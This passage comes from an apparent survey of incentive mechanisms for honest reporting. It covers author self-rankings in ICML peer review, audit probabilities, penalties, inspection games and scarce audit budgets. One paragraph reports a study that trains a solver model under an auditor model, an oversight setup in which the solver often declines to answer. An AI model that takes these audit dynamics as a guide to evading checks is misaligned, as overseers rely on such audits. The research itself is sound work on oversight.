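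Alon and colleagues show that preventing such deals makes nominations almost useless. Suppose a rule selects *k* of *n* people and no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. When nobody nominates anyone, at least two people have a chance of no more than *k*/(*n* − 1) of being selected. If those two nominate each other, at least one of them cannot gain. If that person then withdraws her own nomination, her chance of being selected stays the same, but she is now the only person with a nomination. The rule therefore guarantees at most *k*/(*n* − 1) of the possible nominations, while selecting people at random would give *k*/*n*. With 100 people and ten places, that is 10.1% compared with 10%. The result holds even if the rule only has to prevent misreporting by pairs.

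People may also misreport without any agreement. Olckers and Walsh describe studies in which employees competing for promotion marked down their co-workers and entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family. An impartial rule removes the selfish reason for marking down a rival, but not the reason for favouring a relative, which doesn't depend on one's own chance of winning.

Collusion is less of a threat among co-authors in the same block if the assumptions of Guo and colleagues hold. By the convexity argument above, no combination of rankings gives any of them more than they would get if everyone ranked honestly. Collusion becomes a risk again if, for example, one author needs a good score for a particular paper and persuades the others to rank it first. Guo and colleagues leave group manipulation for future work.

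You-Rank-We-Rank has a different weakness, because it corrects scores only within one developer's list. A developer can regain the extra chance of a lucky score by persuading another company to submit a copy of its model, and neither company has to misrank anything.

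## How much authors' rankings improve review scores

An honest ranking is only worth collecting if it brings the adjusted scores closer to the true ones. Su proves that when the ranking is correct, the total squared error of the adjusted scores is no larger than that of the raw scores, whatever errors the reviewers make.

If we again picture lists of scores as points in space, the adjusted scores are the closest point to the raw ones in the region that fits the ranking. If the ranking is correct, the true scores also lie in this region, and so does the straight line from them to the adjusted scores. In the triangle formed by the raw, adjusted and true scores, the angle at the adjusted scores must then be at least 90°. If it were smaller, a small step from the adjusted scores towards the true ones would stay in the region and come closer to the raw scores, which is impossible because the adjusted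 scores are already the closest point. The side opposite this angle, from the raw scores to the true ones, is therefore the longest.

In the earlier example with true scores of 4 and 2, raw scores of 2.5 and 3.5 have a total squared error of 4.5. Pooling changes both to 3 and reduces the error to 2.

A single paper can still end up with a less accurate score. If two papers have true scores of 6 and 5 and raw scores of 6 and 8, pooling gives both a 7. The total squared error falls from 9 to 5, but the first paper's score, which was correct, is now a point too high. Pooling also can't correct an error that affects all of an author's papers equally, because it doesn't change their total score.

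### When the gain is large

Suppose an author has *n* papers and the reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected total squared error of the raw scores is *n*σ². If the true scores of her best and worst papers differ by at most *V*, the corresponding error of the adjusted scores grows only as

*n*^(1/3) × σ^(4/3) × *V*^(2/3).

With eight times as many papers in the same range, the raw error is eight times as large, but the adjusted error only about doubles. Doubling σ multiplies the raw error by 4 and the adjusted error by about 2.5.

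When many papers share a limited range, some must be close in quality, so reviewers' errors often put them in the wrong order. The author's ranking exposes these mistakes, and pooling the misordered scores averages their errors, which partly cancel out. Noisier reviews produce more mistakes for the ranking to expose. But if an author's papers have true scores of 9, 5 and 1 and the errors are around one point, the raw scores will almost always be in the right order. The appraiser then has nothing to pool, and the error stays close to *n*σ².

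The formula is of little use for authors with only a few papers. Su's result is for large *n* and places the worst-case error between about 0.41 and 7.56 times the expression above. With a range of 3 points and a σ of 1.5, the upper figure falls below the raw error only when an author has about 42 papers. We can calculate the gain directly for two equally good papers. Half of the expected squared error comes from the difference between the two papers' errors, and pooling the scores removes that half. Pooling happens only when the raw scores contradict the ranking, which is half the time, so the error falls by a quarter on average.

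*Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* extends the accuracy results to other score distributions and shows that, when the range of true scores is limited, no method could do much better in the worst case.

These results require a correct ranking. Su leaves open whether a ranking with fewer mistakes always produces more accurate scores. A conference that adopts the mechanism is therefore relying on three separate claims:

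- Authors know something about their papers that the reviewers don't.
- Adjusting the scores to fit authors' actual rankings makes them more accurate.
- Authors still rank honestly when the rankings affect decisions.

Trials at ICML have tested the first two, but there is almost no evidence yet on the last.

### The ICML 2023 trial

*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the 18,535 authors who submitted 6,538 papers to the conference that year. Of these authors, 4,505 had submitted more than one paper. The survey, sent on 26 January 2023, right after the submission deadline, asked these 4,505 authors to rank their papers and told them that their answers would not affect any decisions. About 30% of all authors completed the survey, and 1,342 of them provided rankings, which covered 2,592 papers.

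Nobody knows the true quality of these papers, so Su and colleagues checked reviews against each other. For each of the 2,530 ranked papers with at least two reviews, they used the score from one randomly chosen review as the raw score and the average of the others as a proxy for the true score. The proxy has errors, but on average these add the same amount to the squared errors of the raw and adjusted scores. The difference between those squared errors is therefore a fair estimate of the real improvement, as long as a paper's reviews are independent and correct on average.

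| How co-authors' rankings were combined | Mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (raw scores) | 2.57 | |
| Average over all authors who ranked the paper | 1.97 | 23.5% |
| One author per paper, starting with the longest ranking | 2.02 | 21.3% |
| Blocks of papers with the same authors | 2.07 | 19.4% |

Under the theory's assumptions, the last two methods give authors an incentive to report truthfully, while simple averaging generally doesn't. Preserving that incentive would therefore have reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points.

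However, conferences usually use more than one review per paper. When Su and colleagues used the average of two reviews as the raw score, they reported a reduction of only 8–9%. (The errors printed in the same table imply 11–13%, so some of its figures must be wrong.) These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because if a paper has three reviews, the proxy's own errors make up about a third of the measured error in the first test and two thirds in the second. But the absolute reduction also fell, from about 0.6 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This fits the theory, in which less noisy scores improve less.

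The gain also depended on how many papers an author had ranked. The mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors with 17. In their 2026 rejoinder, Su and colleagues tested dividing long lists by topic. This changed the adjusted errors to 2.10 and 1.35, spreading the benefit more evenly, and the overall reduction was still about 21%. If every author with several papers had provided a ranking, the rankings would have covered 77% of the submissions.

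### How much of the gain comes from authors' knowledge?

Some of this improvement would have occurred even if authors had ranked their papers at random. A random order of two papers contradicts the raw scores half the time, and pooling then removes both the difference between their errors and any real difference in quality. This reduces the expected squared error whenever the true scores differ by less than about 1.4 standard deviations of the reviewers' errors. If each paper in the trial had three equally noisy reviews, the limit for scores from a single review was a little under 2 points. Many pairs of papers probably differed by less than that, since the average score after authors replied to the reviews was 4.32 for rejected papers and 5.93 for papers accepted as posters.

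Su and colleagues don't compare the error reduction with the reduction random rankings would have produced. The trial therefore shows that the adjustment made single review scores more accurate, but not how much of the improvement was due to what authors knew.

Other results show that the rankings did contain information. Before authors replied to the reviews, their top-ranked papers had an average review score of 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50. ICML accepted 38% of the top-ranked papers and 26% of the bottom-ranked ones. But for 42% of authors, the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one.

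Su and colleagues also compared the 81 highest-scoring papers with the 81 that ICML chose for talks. The top 81 by raw score included 31 of the chosen papers, and the top 81 by adjusted score included 32. When they reversed the rankings of a randomly chosen 20% of authors, the top 81 by adjusted score included only 26, five fewer than with the raw scores.

Authors make mistakes when they rank their papers. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of papers, they disagreed about 30% of the time. If co-authors make mistakes independently and equally often, each must get nearly a fifth of these comparisons wrong. The adjustment can tolerate some errors. In a simulation where an author correctly orders two papers that are one point apart only 73% of the time, it still reduced the squared error by 9–14%. Random ranking errors also did limited damage in the leaderboard simulations.

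All these tests treat the average opinion of many reviewers as a paper's true quality. They can show that an author knows something her particular reviewers missed, but not that she sees merit that reviewers in general would overlook. Showing that would require a measure of quality from outside the review process.

### Rankings and later impact

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted the citations that papers from the 2023 trial received in the 16 months from July 2023. They found citation records for 1,527 papers by 797 authors who had ranked at least two of them, and compared each author's top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers. They also counted GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark or endorse a code project, for 678 papers.

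| | Top-ranked papers | Bottom-ranked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean citations, accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Median citations, accepted papers | 8 | 6 |
| Mean citations, rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Median citations, rejected papers | 3 | 2 |
| Mean GitHub stars, accepted papers | 755 | 347 |
| Mean GitHub stars, rejected papers | 90 | 33 |

Top-ranked papers got about twice as many citations on average, but the medians are much closer. The rankings mainly helped identify the few papers that became very widely cited. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the top choice of at least one author. Some of these would be expected by chance, because a paper by an author with two submissions has a 50% chance of being ranked first at random, and a higher chance of being someone's top choice if several co-authors rank it. By comparison, 14 of the 22 had the highest initial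 review score among an author's papers.

Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. Among accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first among their submissions but which received the lowest final review score of them. The gap between the top and bottom groups was 13.5 citations when papers were grouped by ranking and 7.9 when they were grouped by final review score. With 280 authors in this comparison, moving that one paper from the low-scoring to the high-scoring group could have widened the review-score gap by up to 7 citations, enough to eliminate the difference between the two methods. The evidence from rejected papers is stronger, with a gap of 6.1 citations for rankings and 0.8 for final review scores.

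Comparing papers by the same author rules out many other explanations, such as the author's fame or a popular research area. The average dates when top- and bottom-ranked papers appeared online were only four days apart, and the pattern remained when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations.

It's harder to rule out that authors put more effort into their favourites. Su and colleagues point out that top-ranked papers were already ahead in the first two months after the conference opened, too soon for publicity there to have produced many citations. But more than half of the papers were online before authors saw their reviews, so authors could have been promoting their favourites for months. They may also have spent more time improving the code for those papers, which would affect GitHub stars. The study is good evidence that authors' rankings contain information about future impact that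 review scores don't, but some of that information may be about which papers the authors planned to put more effort into.

### How ICML used the rankings in 2026

After further trials in 2024 and 2025, ICML brought the rankings into its review process in 2026. Su and Su explain that the organisers average the adjusted scores over all the authors who ranked a paper, because this reduced the error most in the earlier trials, although it doesn't generally keep authors honest. They then sort the papers into a few categories by the size of the difference between the adjusted score and the initial review score. Area chairs see the category, but not whether the authors' rankings moved the score up or down.

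Hiding the direction prevents area chairs from adopting the authors' opinions, but it also changes the incentives. Suppose an author's two papers, both written alone, get raw scores of 6 and 8, and she has ranked the first one higher. Both scores move by one point, so both papers get the same flag, and the paper she thinks reviewers overrated may get another review as well as the one she thinks they underrated.

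The theorem on honest ranking assumes that authors benefit from the adjusted scores, and no one has proved a similar result for these flags. An author who expects both her papers to be rejected might welcome another review of each, and a ranking that contradicts the reviewers makes another review more likely. An author who is happy with her chances can declare all her papers equal, which leaves the scores unchanged and avoids any flag.

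ICML reports in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that the program chairs chose 53 initial candidates for the outstanding paper award using reviewer scores and nominations from area chairs, rather than authors' rankings.

### Honesty when rankings have consequences

Authors in the 2023 trial had nothing to gain by lying, so their rankings can't show what they would do if decisions depended on those rankings. In the survey, 59.4% said they would probably give the same ranking if the conference used it. This is only a statement of intent, and about 40% of respondents did not make it.

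Su and colleagues describe several reasons for misranking that the theory leaves out. An author may favour papers on which she is the first author, or a professor may promote the work of a student who is looking for a job. An author may also want a weak paper accepted now and be content to submit a stronger one to the next conference. The acceptance curves that Wen and colleagues measured also level off at high scores, so even an author who only cares about acceptances can gain by lying.

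Wang and Shi, in *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), note that because major conferences take place every year, authors could try different ranking strategies and learn which work. They propose using reviewers' rankings instead. If authors do learn this way, honest rankings in the first year would be weak evidence of honesty in later years.

Su and colleagues think the best test is a randomised experiment in which some authors' rankings affect decisions and others' don't. If authors knew which group they were in before ranking their papers, a conference could compare how well the two groups' rankings predict independent reviews or later citations. They wrote in May 2026 that a randomised experiment was under way at ICML, with findings expected later that year. However, its stated purpose is to measure the effect of ranking length. No results appear to have been published by early October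 2026.

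## Audits and penalties that make a false report unprofitable

An appraiser can't tell from a ranking whether any item meets a fixed standard, and a ranking is useless when the owner has only one item. He can handle both cases if he can pay for an audit that reveals the truth. He only needs to audit enough reports that lying loses money on average.

### How often the appraiser has to audit

Suppose an owner gains *g* from a false report that nobody discovers. The appraiser audits her with probability *p*, and an audit always reveals the truth. If she has lied, she loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. An honest owner gains nothing and pays nothing. On average, a lie brings in

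(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *F*,

which is zero or less when

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the appraiser has to audit with a probability of at least 0.20. At that rate, a liar has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, so she breaks even. The appraiser has to estimate her gain correctly, though. If a false report is worth 20 to her, he has to audit with a probability of about 0.33.

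Real audits make mistakes. Let *d* be the chance that an audit exposes a lie and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags an honest report, in which case the honest owner also pays *F*. A liar now gets (1 − *pd*) × *g* − *pd* × *F* on average, while an honest owner loses *pf* × *F*. Honesty is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *g*/(*d* × *g* + (*d* − *f*) × *F*).

If audits catch 60% of lies and flag 10% of honest reports, the minimum is 10/26, or about 0.385. Missed lies account for most of the increase, since the minimum would be 0.333 without false alarms. False alarms raise it further because an honest owner is sometimes penalized too. If an audit flags honest reports as often as false ones, no penalty gives the owner a reason to be honest.

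### When penalties have a limit

Both formulas suggest that an appraiser could skip nearly all his audits by threatening an enormous penalty. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, associate this idea with the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. They rule out such penalties in their own model by assuming that nobody can pay more than he owns, and point out that the law also limits punishment. The table shows the effect of such a cap when the gain is 10. The imperfect audits have the error rates given above.

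| Largest possible penalty | Minimum audit probability, perfect audits | Minimum audit probability, imperfect audits | Average loss of an honest owner, imperfect audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.67 | Impossible | |

The appraiser can always keep owners honest by auditing often enough if the audits are perfect. When audits are imperfect, even auditing every time isn't enough if the cap is below *g* × (1 − *d*)/(*d* − *f*), which is 8 here. A small company that stands to gain a lot may therefore lie even if it knows it will be audited.

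The last column is an argument against very large penalties. They reduce the number of audits needed, but honest owners lose more on average, and the loss falls entirely on the few whom the auditor wrongly flags.

The penalty can be exclusion instead of a fine. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) considers agents who compete for a resource over many rounds by reporting how much they value it. In the simplest version, the organiser audits with the same probability in every round and permanently excludes anyone it catches winning by exaggerating. Over 1,000 rounds with an audit probability of 0.1, the organiser carries out 100 audits on average, and each agent can expect to win by exaggerating at most ten times, including the time it is caught. An excluded agent loses whatever it would have won later, so this penalty is also capped, and it falls to zero in the final round.

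### Which reports to audit

So far, the appraiser has audited every kind of report at the same rate. Economists study better audit policies under the name *costly state verification*. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that shares a project's return with an investor. Only the firm knows the return unless somebody pays for an audit.

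If the payment varied among reports that don't lead to an audit, the firm would always choose the report with the smallest payment. The firm must therefore pay one fixed amount whenever there is no audit. A firm that earns too little to pay that amount asks for an audit and then pays less. Townsend proves that, under his assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when the return is below some threshold. This resembles a bond, on which a firm either pays a fixed sum or goes bankrupt, in which case investors pay to find out what is left. It also resembles an insurance policy with a deductible, where the insurer checks only losses large enough to claim for.

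Low reports need checking here because a firm with a high return is tempted to submit one. Border and Sobel find more generally that an efficient appraiser audits a report only if someone else is tempted to make it. A tax office therefore concentrates on people who report low incomes, and a safety regulator would concentrate on products whose makers report them as safe.

### Random audits and rewards for honesty

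Deterring false reports usually doesn't require auditing every low report. Townsend shows this with a firm that has only two possible returns. If the investor always audits a report of the low return, a firm with the high return strictly prefers to tell the truth. The investor can then skip a few audits without tempting the firm to lie, and a firm whose return really is low saves the cost of those audits. With no limit on punishment, the audit probability could come arbitrarily close to zero, but no rate would be optimal because a rate of exactly zero deters nobody.

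Border and Sobel work out an example with a tax office and taxpayers, half of whom have a wealth of 1, a quarter 2 and a quarter 3. An audit costs the office 1 and always reveals the truth, and the office takes everything from anyone it catches lying. The office does best with the following rules.

| Reported wealth | Chance of an audit | Tax if there is no audit | Tax if an audit confirms the report |
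|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.2 | |

A taxpayer with 3 keeps 0.8 if he is honest. If he claims 2, he has an 80% chance of keeping 1, and if he claims 1, he has a 40% chance of keeping 2, so he can't gain by either lie. The office collects 1.45 per taxpayer on average and spends 0.35 on audits, which leaves 1.1. Without audits, it could collect only the 1 that everybody can afford. If it had to audit each report either always or never, it could also keep no more than 1.

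Border and Sobel show that in an efficient scheme an audit never leaves an honest taxpayer worse off. For example, an honest taxpayer with a wealth of 2 pays all of it but gets it back if he is audited. The tax office could instead charge him a flat 1.6, which would cost him the same on average. But a richer taxpayer who claims to have 2 never gets the refund, so he loses more under the refund scheme than under the flat tax and has less reason to lie.

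We can add such a reward to the first model. If an owner gets *b* whenever an audit confirms her report, honesty pays when

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F* + *b*).

A reward therefore has the same effect on the audit rate as an increase in the penalty, which is useful when the law caps penalties. With imperfect audits, some liars collect the reward too, and *F* + *b* replaces *F* in the earlier formula. In the last row of the table on capped penalties, even constant audits weren't enough. A reward of 10 would lower the minimum audit probability to 0.74, although the appraiser would have to pay most honest owners he audits.

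Rewards need a cap as well. In Border and Sobel's example, the tax office could audit reports of 2 only 1% of the time and pay honest taxpayers 47.5 when it did. Its average net revenue would rise from 1.1 to about 1.12, but taxpayers might reasonably doubt that they would ever be paid.

Border and Sobel assume that taxpayers care only about their average wealth. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied taxpayers who dislike risk and also found, under very general conditions, that the tax office should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers found to be honest. When taxpayers dislike risk, making the difference between the two tax bills as large as possible is generally inefficient, because uncertainty itself makes them worse off.

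### Giving honest owners less than they ask for

An appraiser can also discourage lies by making unaudited claims less valuable. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a regulator who gives out free emission permits. Each firm wants as many permits as possible, while the regulator wants to give each firm what it needs, which only the firm knows. The regulator can't audit every firm, and his harshest penalty for lying is to give a firm no permits.

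The worked example has two firms and one audit. Each firm's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the regulator's loss from giving a firm the wrong amount follows a particular formula. We can calculate how much honest firms with different needs get under the best rules.

| Need of an honest firm | Chance of an audit | Permits after an audit | Permits without an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
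| 0.10 | 0 | | 0.16 |
| 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

A firm that truthfully reports needing 0.80 permits gets only 0.69 if the regulator audits the other firm. Because firms are honest under these rules, the regulator knows this is too little. But if he gave it the full 0.80, a firm that needed only 0.10 would do better to claim 0.80. It would have a 23% chance of escaping the audit, so the lie would be worth 0.19 permits on average, compared with 0.16 for being honest. At 0.69, the lie is also worth 0.16, so the firm has no reason to tell it.

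Every false claim above the cut-off of 0.16 gives a firm 0.16 on average. If one false claim were worth less than the others, the regulator would be auditing that claim more often than necessary or cutting it too much. Firms with very low needs get more than they need, because they have little to lose and would otherwise be the most tempted to exaggerate.

Brzustowski and Erlanson accept that treating equally honest firms differently may look unfair. They suggest seeing the smaller amount as what a firm can get from its report alone, with the full amount available only after an audit. For a safety regulator, the equivalent might be to give an unaudited product a more restricted licence than its maker's test results would justify.

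### A smaller penalty for owning up

An owner who has already broken a rule may hide the violation if admitting it brings the full penalty. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed a rule under which an offender who reports himself pays a smaller but certain penalty instead of a larger one he might escape.

Suppose a manufacturer has gained 10 by skipping a required test. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the regulator finds out, takes back the 10 and charges another 40, so silence costs it 15 on average. If the regulator instead lets it keep the gain and pay a penalty of 12 when it reports itself, it will report. This offer doesn't encourage firms to skip the test, because the penalty is more than they gain. The reduced penalty has to be between 10 and 15. If it were 8, firms would skip the test, report themselves and be 2 better off, and if it were 20, they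 would keep quiet.

The regulator saves the cost of investigating firms that report themselves and may also learn of a danger in time to act. Those firms avoid the risk of a much larger loss. But the reduced penalty works only if silence remains risky. If the chance of discovery fell from 30% to 20%, silence would cost 10 on average, and no firm would pay 12 to confess.

Existing law uses similar incentives. US federal sentencing guidelines recommend harsher penalties for organisations that don't report their own offences, and hit-and-run laws generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident.

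### Why audit if everybody is honest?

All these schemes require the appraiser to keep auditing at the announced rate. But if a scheme works, all the reports are true, so each audit costs money and finds nothing. Border and Sobel's tax office has even less reason to audit, because it knows that some audits will require it to refund the tax. If owners expect the appraiser to audit less, they may start to lie.

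The *inspection game* describes what happens when the appraiser can't commit to an audit rate. This example uses the original gain of 10 and penalty of 40. An audit costs the appraiser 2, and catching a liar is worth 20 to him. Each cell gives the owner's payoff and then the appraiser's.

| | Appraiser audits | Appraiser doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is honest | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Owner lies | −40, 18 | 10, 0 |

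If the appraiser never audits, the owner lies. If she always lies, he audits. If he always audits, she is honest, and then he has no reason to audit. In the only equilibrium, both act at random. He audits 20% of the time, which makes her indifferent between honesty and lying, and she lies 10% of the time, which makes his expected gain from an audit equal to its cost.

In this game, a larger penalty reduces how often the appraiser audits but not how often the owner lies. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the appraiser needs to audit only 10% of the time to keep the owner indifferent between lying and telling the truth. She still lies 10% of the time, because that figure depends on the appraiser's costs and benefits. With fewer audits, the share of reports that are undetected lies rises from 8% to 9%. To make her lie less, we have to make audits cheaper or catching a liar more valuable to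 the appraiser, for instance by letting him keep the fine.

The cost of an audit may vary from day to day. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) models an administrator who audits a report only if he expects to gain more than the audit costs. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6 and he expects to gain 3, users face a 25% chance of an audit. As users become more honest, his expected gain falls, and once it is below 2 he stops auditing.

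Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same reasoning to training AI models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. In the equilibrium of their game, the share of good answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

With a reward of 20, a cost of 2 and no penalty for false alarms, the share of good answers is 90%, as in the inspection game above. If the auditor also loses 5 whenever it challenges a good answer, the share falls to 72%. Penalising false alarms makes auditing less worthwhile, so the solver must give more bad answers before the auditor is willing to challenge any.

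Agarwal and colleagues point out that training doesn't generally settle at this equilibrium. They therefore use a program that changes the rewards during training, choosing among eight sets and favouring those that have worked well. They tested this with two copies of a small language model for coding. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor could try to write a test that the program would fail. The share of problems that the solver answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%. It ended at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards.

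On a separate set of 400 coding problems, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for one trained with fixed rewards. But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems, and it scored worse on the researchers' measure of overall value. The researchers also ran each method only once. The experiment doesn't directly test the commitment problem, because the solvers with fixed rewards stayed close to their original error rate rather than becoming reliable and then getting worse as the auditor lost interest.

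### Making the promise to audit believable

Border and Sobel illustrate the problem with bandits who demand tribute from a village and search the homes of those who claim to be poor. Honest villagers would need to believe that the bandits, after going to the trouble of a search, will hand back what they took. Border and Sobel show that bandits who can't make anyone believe this, and who always take everything they find, gain nothing from searching at random. In the tax example, the same lack of credibility would reduce the office's net revenue from 1.1 to 1. Border and Sobel suggest that the bandits might make their promise believable by swearing an oath by a vengeful god, or by setting up a bureaucracy whose staff have their own reasons to follow the rules.

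*Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) supports the second suggestion. In its model, the government hands control of tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. This achieves the same welfare as if the government could fully commit to an audit policy. The government does worse if it keeps control and promises to meet the same totals itself. Audits must be worthwhile for the manager even when taxpayers are honest, so paying him only for the liars he catches would bring back the original problem. He might also lie about what he finds, which requires separate safeguards.

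### Evidence that owners can falsify

A dishonest owner may also try to mislead the auditor. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) study settings where people can falsify evidence at a cost. For example, some parents give false addresses to get their children into better schools, and some doctors put patients on more intensive treatment to move them up the waiting list for an organ. In the model, each person can submit their natural score for free, but submitting any other score has a cost. That cost may depend on the person's natural score and their skill at cheating.

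Suppose a regulator wants to approve only products with a natural score of at least 6. Approval is worth 10 to the owner, and each point of falsification costs her 3, so she is willing to add up to 3.33 points. If the pass mark is 6, products with natural scores as low as 2.67 will pass. The regulator could raise the mark to 9.33, which is worth reaching only for owners whose products have a natural score of at least 6. He then approves the right products, but an owner whose product has a natural score of 8 has to spend 4 on falsification to pass.

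Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best mechanism may call for falsified scores. The regulator could avoid this by approving products with a probability that rises by no more than 0.3 per point. An extra point would then be worth at most 3 to the owner, which is the cost of faking it. But some products with scores in the range where the probability rises would get the wrong decision. Both solutions also require the regulator to know the cost of falsification. If one owner can fake a point for 1 instead of 3, she can afford to add 10 points and pass the higher mark with a worthless product.

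Falsification also changes how often the appraiser has to audit. In the earlier example with imperfect audits, an audit caught a lie 60% of the time, and he had to audit with a probability of about 0.385. Suppose an owner can pay to fabricate records that reduce her chance of being caught in an audit from 60% to 20%, while auditors still flag 10% of honest reports. At the same audit rate, she will lie unless the fabrication costs her at least 7.7, more than three quarters of her gain from the lie. If it costs less than 4, even auditing every report won't keep her honest.

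## Sharing a limited number of audits among many parties

An appraiser who can make only a fixed number of audits can't choose each owner's audit probability separately, because auditing one owner leaves fewer audits for the others. Whether an owner gains from lying then depends on how many others lie.

Suppose 100 manufacturers can apply for a safety label that only 40 of their products deserve. As in the last section, a manufacturer that makes a false claim gains 10 if it goes undiscovered and loses 40 if it is discovered, so an audit probability of 0.20 is just enough to deter false claims. The 40 deserving manufacturers always apply. The appraiser can audit ten applications and picks them at random.

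| False applications | All applications | Chance of an audit | Average gain from a false application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.24 | −2.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.10 | 5 |

A manufacturer who expects the others to be honest does best to be honest too. If she expects them all to lie, she does best to lie, because their applications use up most of the audits. Everyone being honest and everyone lying are therefore both equilibria, and with ten audits the appraiser could get either one.

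The appraiser could rule out mass lying by promising to audit slightly more than a fifth of the applications, however many arrive. With 100 applications, he would need to do just over 20 audits. But if the manufacturers believe him, only 40 apply and he does about eight audits. An appraiser may therefore need far more capacity than he ends up using. A government that set his budget by last year's audits could make mass lying possible again.

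### Benefits for everyone above a threshold

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies agencies that score applicants partly on what they say about themselves. An agency that houses homeless people, for example, may combine government records of welfare payments with applicants' statements about drug use. The agency publishes its scoring rule and audit policy, and applicants then report simultaneously, without knowing each other's circumstances. The agency audits up to *B* of them. The benefit is worth 1 to an applicant, and anyone caught lying loses it and pays a fine *c*.

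Without audits, the agency can keep everyone honest only by using a scoring rule that ignores what applicants say about themselves. With audits, it can use their statements, and the best audit policy minimizes the most that any applicant could gain by lying when everyone else is honest.

When everyone who scores above a threshold gets the benefit, an agency following that policy doesn't audit reports that must be true. If it sees a report that can't be true, it audits that report for certain. A report is *suspicious* if it is above the threshold but someone with the same official records could truly be below it, and the agency audits all suspicious reports with equal probability. For example, if two applicants claim a qualifying illness and hospital records already prove the first one's claim, a single audit should go to the second.

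Auditing every suspicious claim with the same probability is best because every lie that gets an applicant over the threshold is worth the same if it escapes an audit. If the agency audited one kind of suspicious claim less often than another, liars would choose that kind, and the agency could reduce their gain by moving audits to it.

The difficulty is working out which reports are suspicious. The agency must decide whether any combination of true answers consistent with the applicant's records would score below the threshold. When many answers constrain each other, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If the agency can check each report quickly, it can also compute the whole policy quickly.

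It is harder still to find out whether the best policy is good enough. Let *L* be the number of other applicants whose honest reports look suspicious. A liar then gains, on average,

1 − (1 + *c*) × E[min(1, *B*/(*L* + 1))].

The last factor is his chance of being audited, given that he shares a limited number of audits with the *L* others. In the table, each of the others is assumed to submit a suspicious report with probability 0.4.

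| Applicants | Audits | Liar's chance of an audit | Smallest fine that deters lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.12 | 7.00 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

Honest applicants therefore weaken the threat of an audit, just as dishonest ones do. An agency can reduce this effect by collecting better records, because each report it can confirm without an audit leaves more audits for the rest.

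Estornell and colleagues show that computing exactly how much an applicant gains by lying can be as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-hard problem, even with two applicants and equally likely characteristics. But an agency that can easily recognise suspicious reports can estimate the gain closely by simulating many random groups of applicants.

### Benefits for the highest scores

An agency with *k* homes to give away might offer them to the *k* highest-scoring applicants. The value of a lie is then no longer fixed, because the lie may not beat the other applicants, and an applicant who might have won honestly gains less from lying. The best policy may have to audit some kinds of claim more than others and ignore some completely. Finding this policy is NP-hard, even with four applicants and an agency that can see immediately which reports must be true.

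A simple alternative is to audit each of the *k* winners with probability *B*/*k*. This is enough to keep everyone honest if

(1 + *c*) × *B*/*k* ≥ 1.

If there are ten homes and the fine is worth as much as a home, five audits are enough to deter lying, however many people apply. More liars don't lower a winner's chance of being audited, because the number of winners is fixed. The best policy is harder to find when audits are scarce, but an agency with enough audits for the simple policy doesn't need to find it.

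With a smaller budget, a liar's gain under the simple policy can be up to 1 − (1 + *c*) × *B*/*k* higher than under the best policy. Suppose three people apply for two homes, the agency can make one audit, and the fine is 0.5. High-priority conditions are so rare that usually nobody claims one, and the agency breaks ties in a fixed order. The applicant who would lose the tie falsely claims a high-priority condition. The agency will always catch him if it audits the only applicant who claims one. If it instead audits one of the two winners at random, it catches him half the time, and he gains 0.25 on average.

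However, auditing all winners equally is the best policy if the agency wants the strongest possible protection against lying, whatever the other applicants' circumstances. With everyone else's reports fixed, a lie either wins a home or doesn't, so all winning lies are again worth the same.

### Preparing for the worst equilibrium

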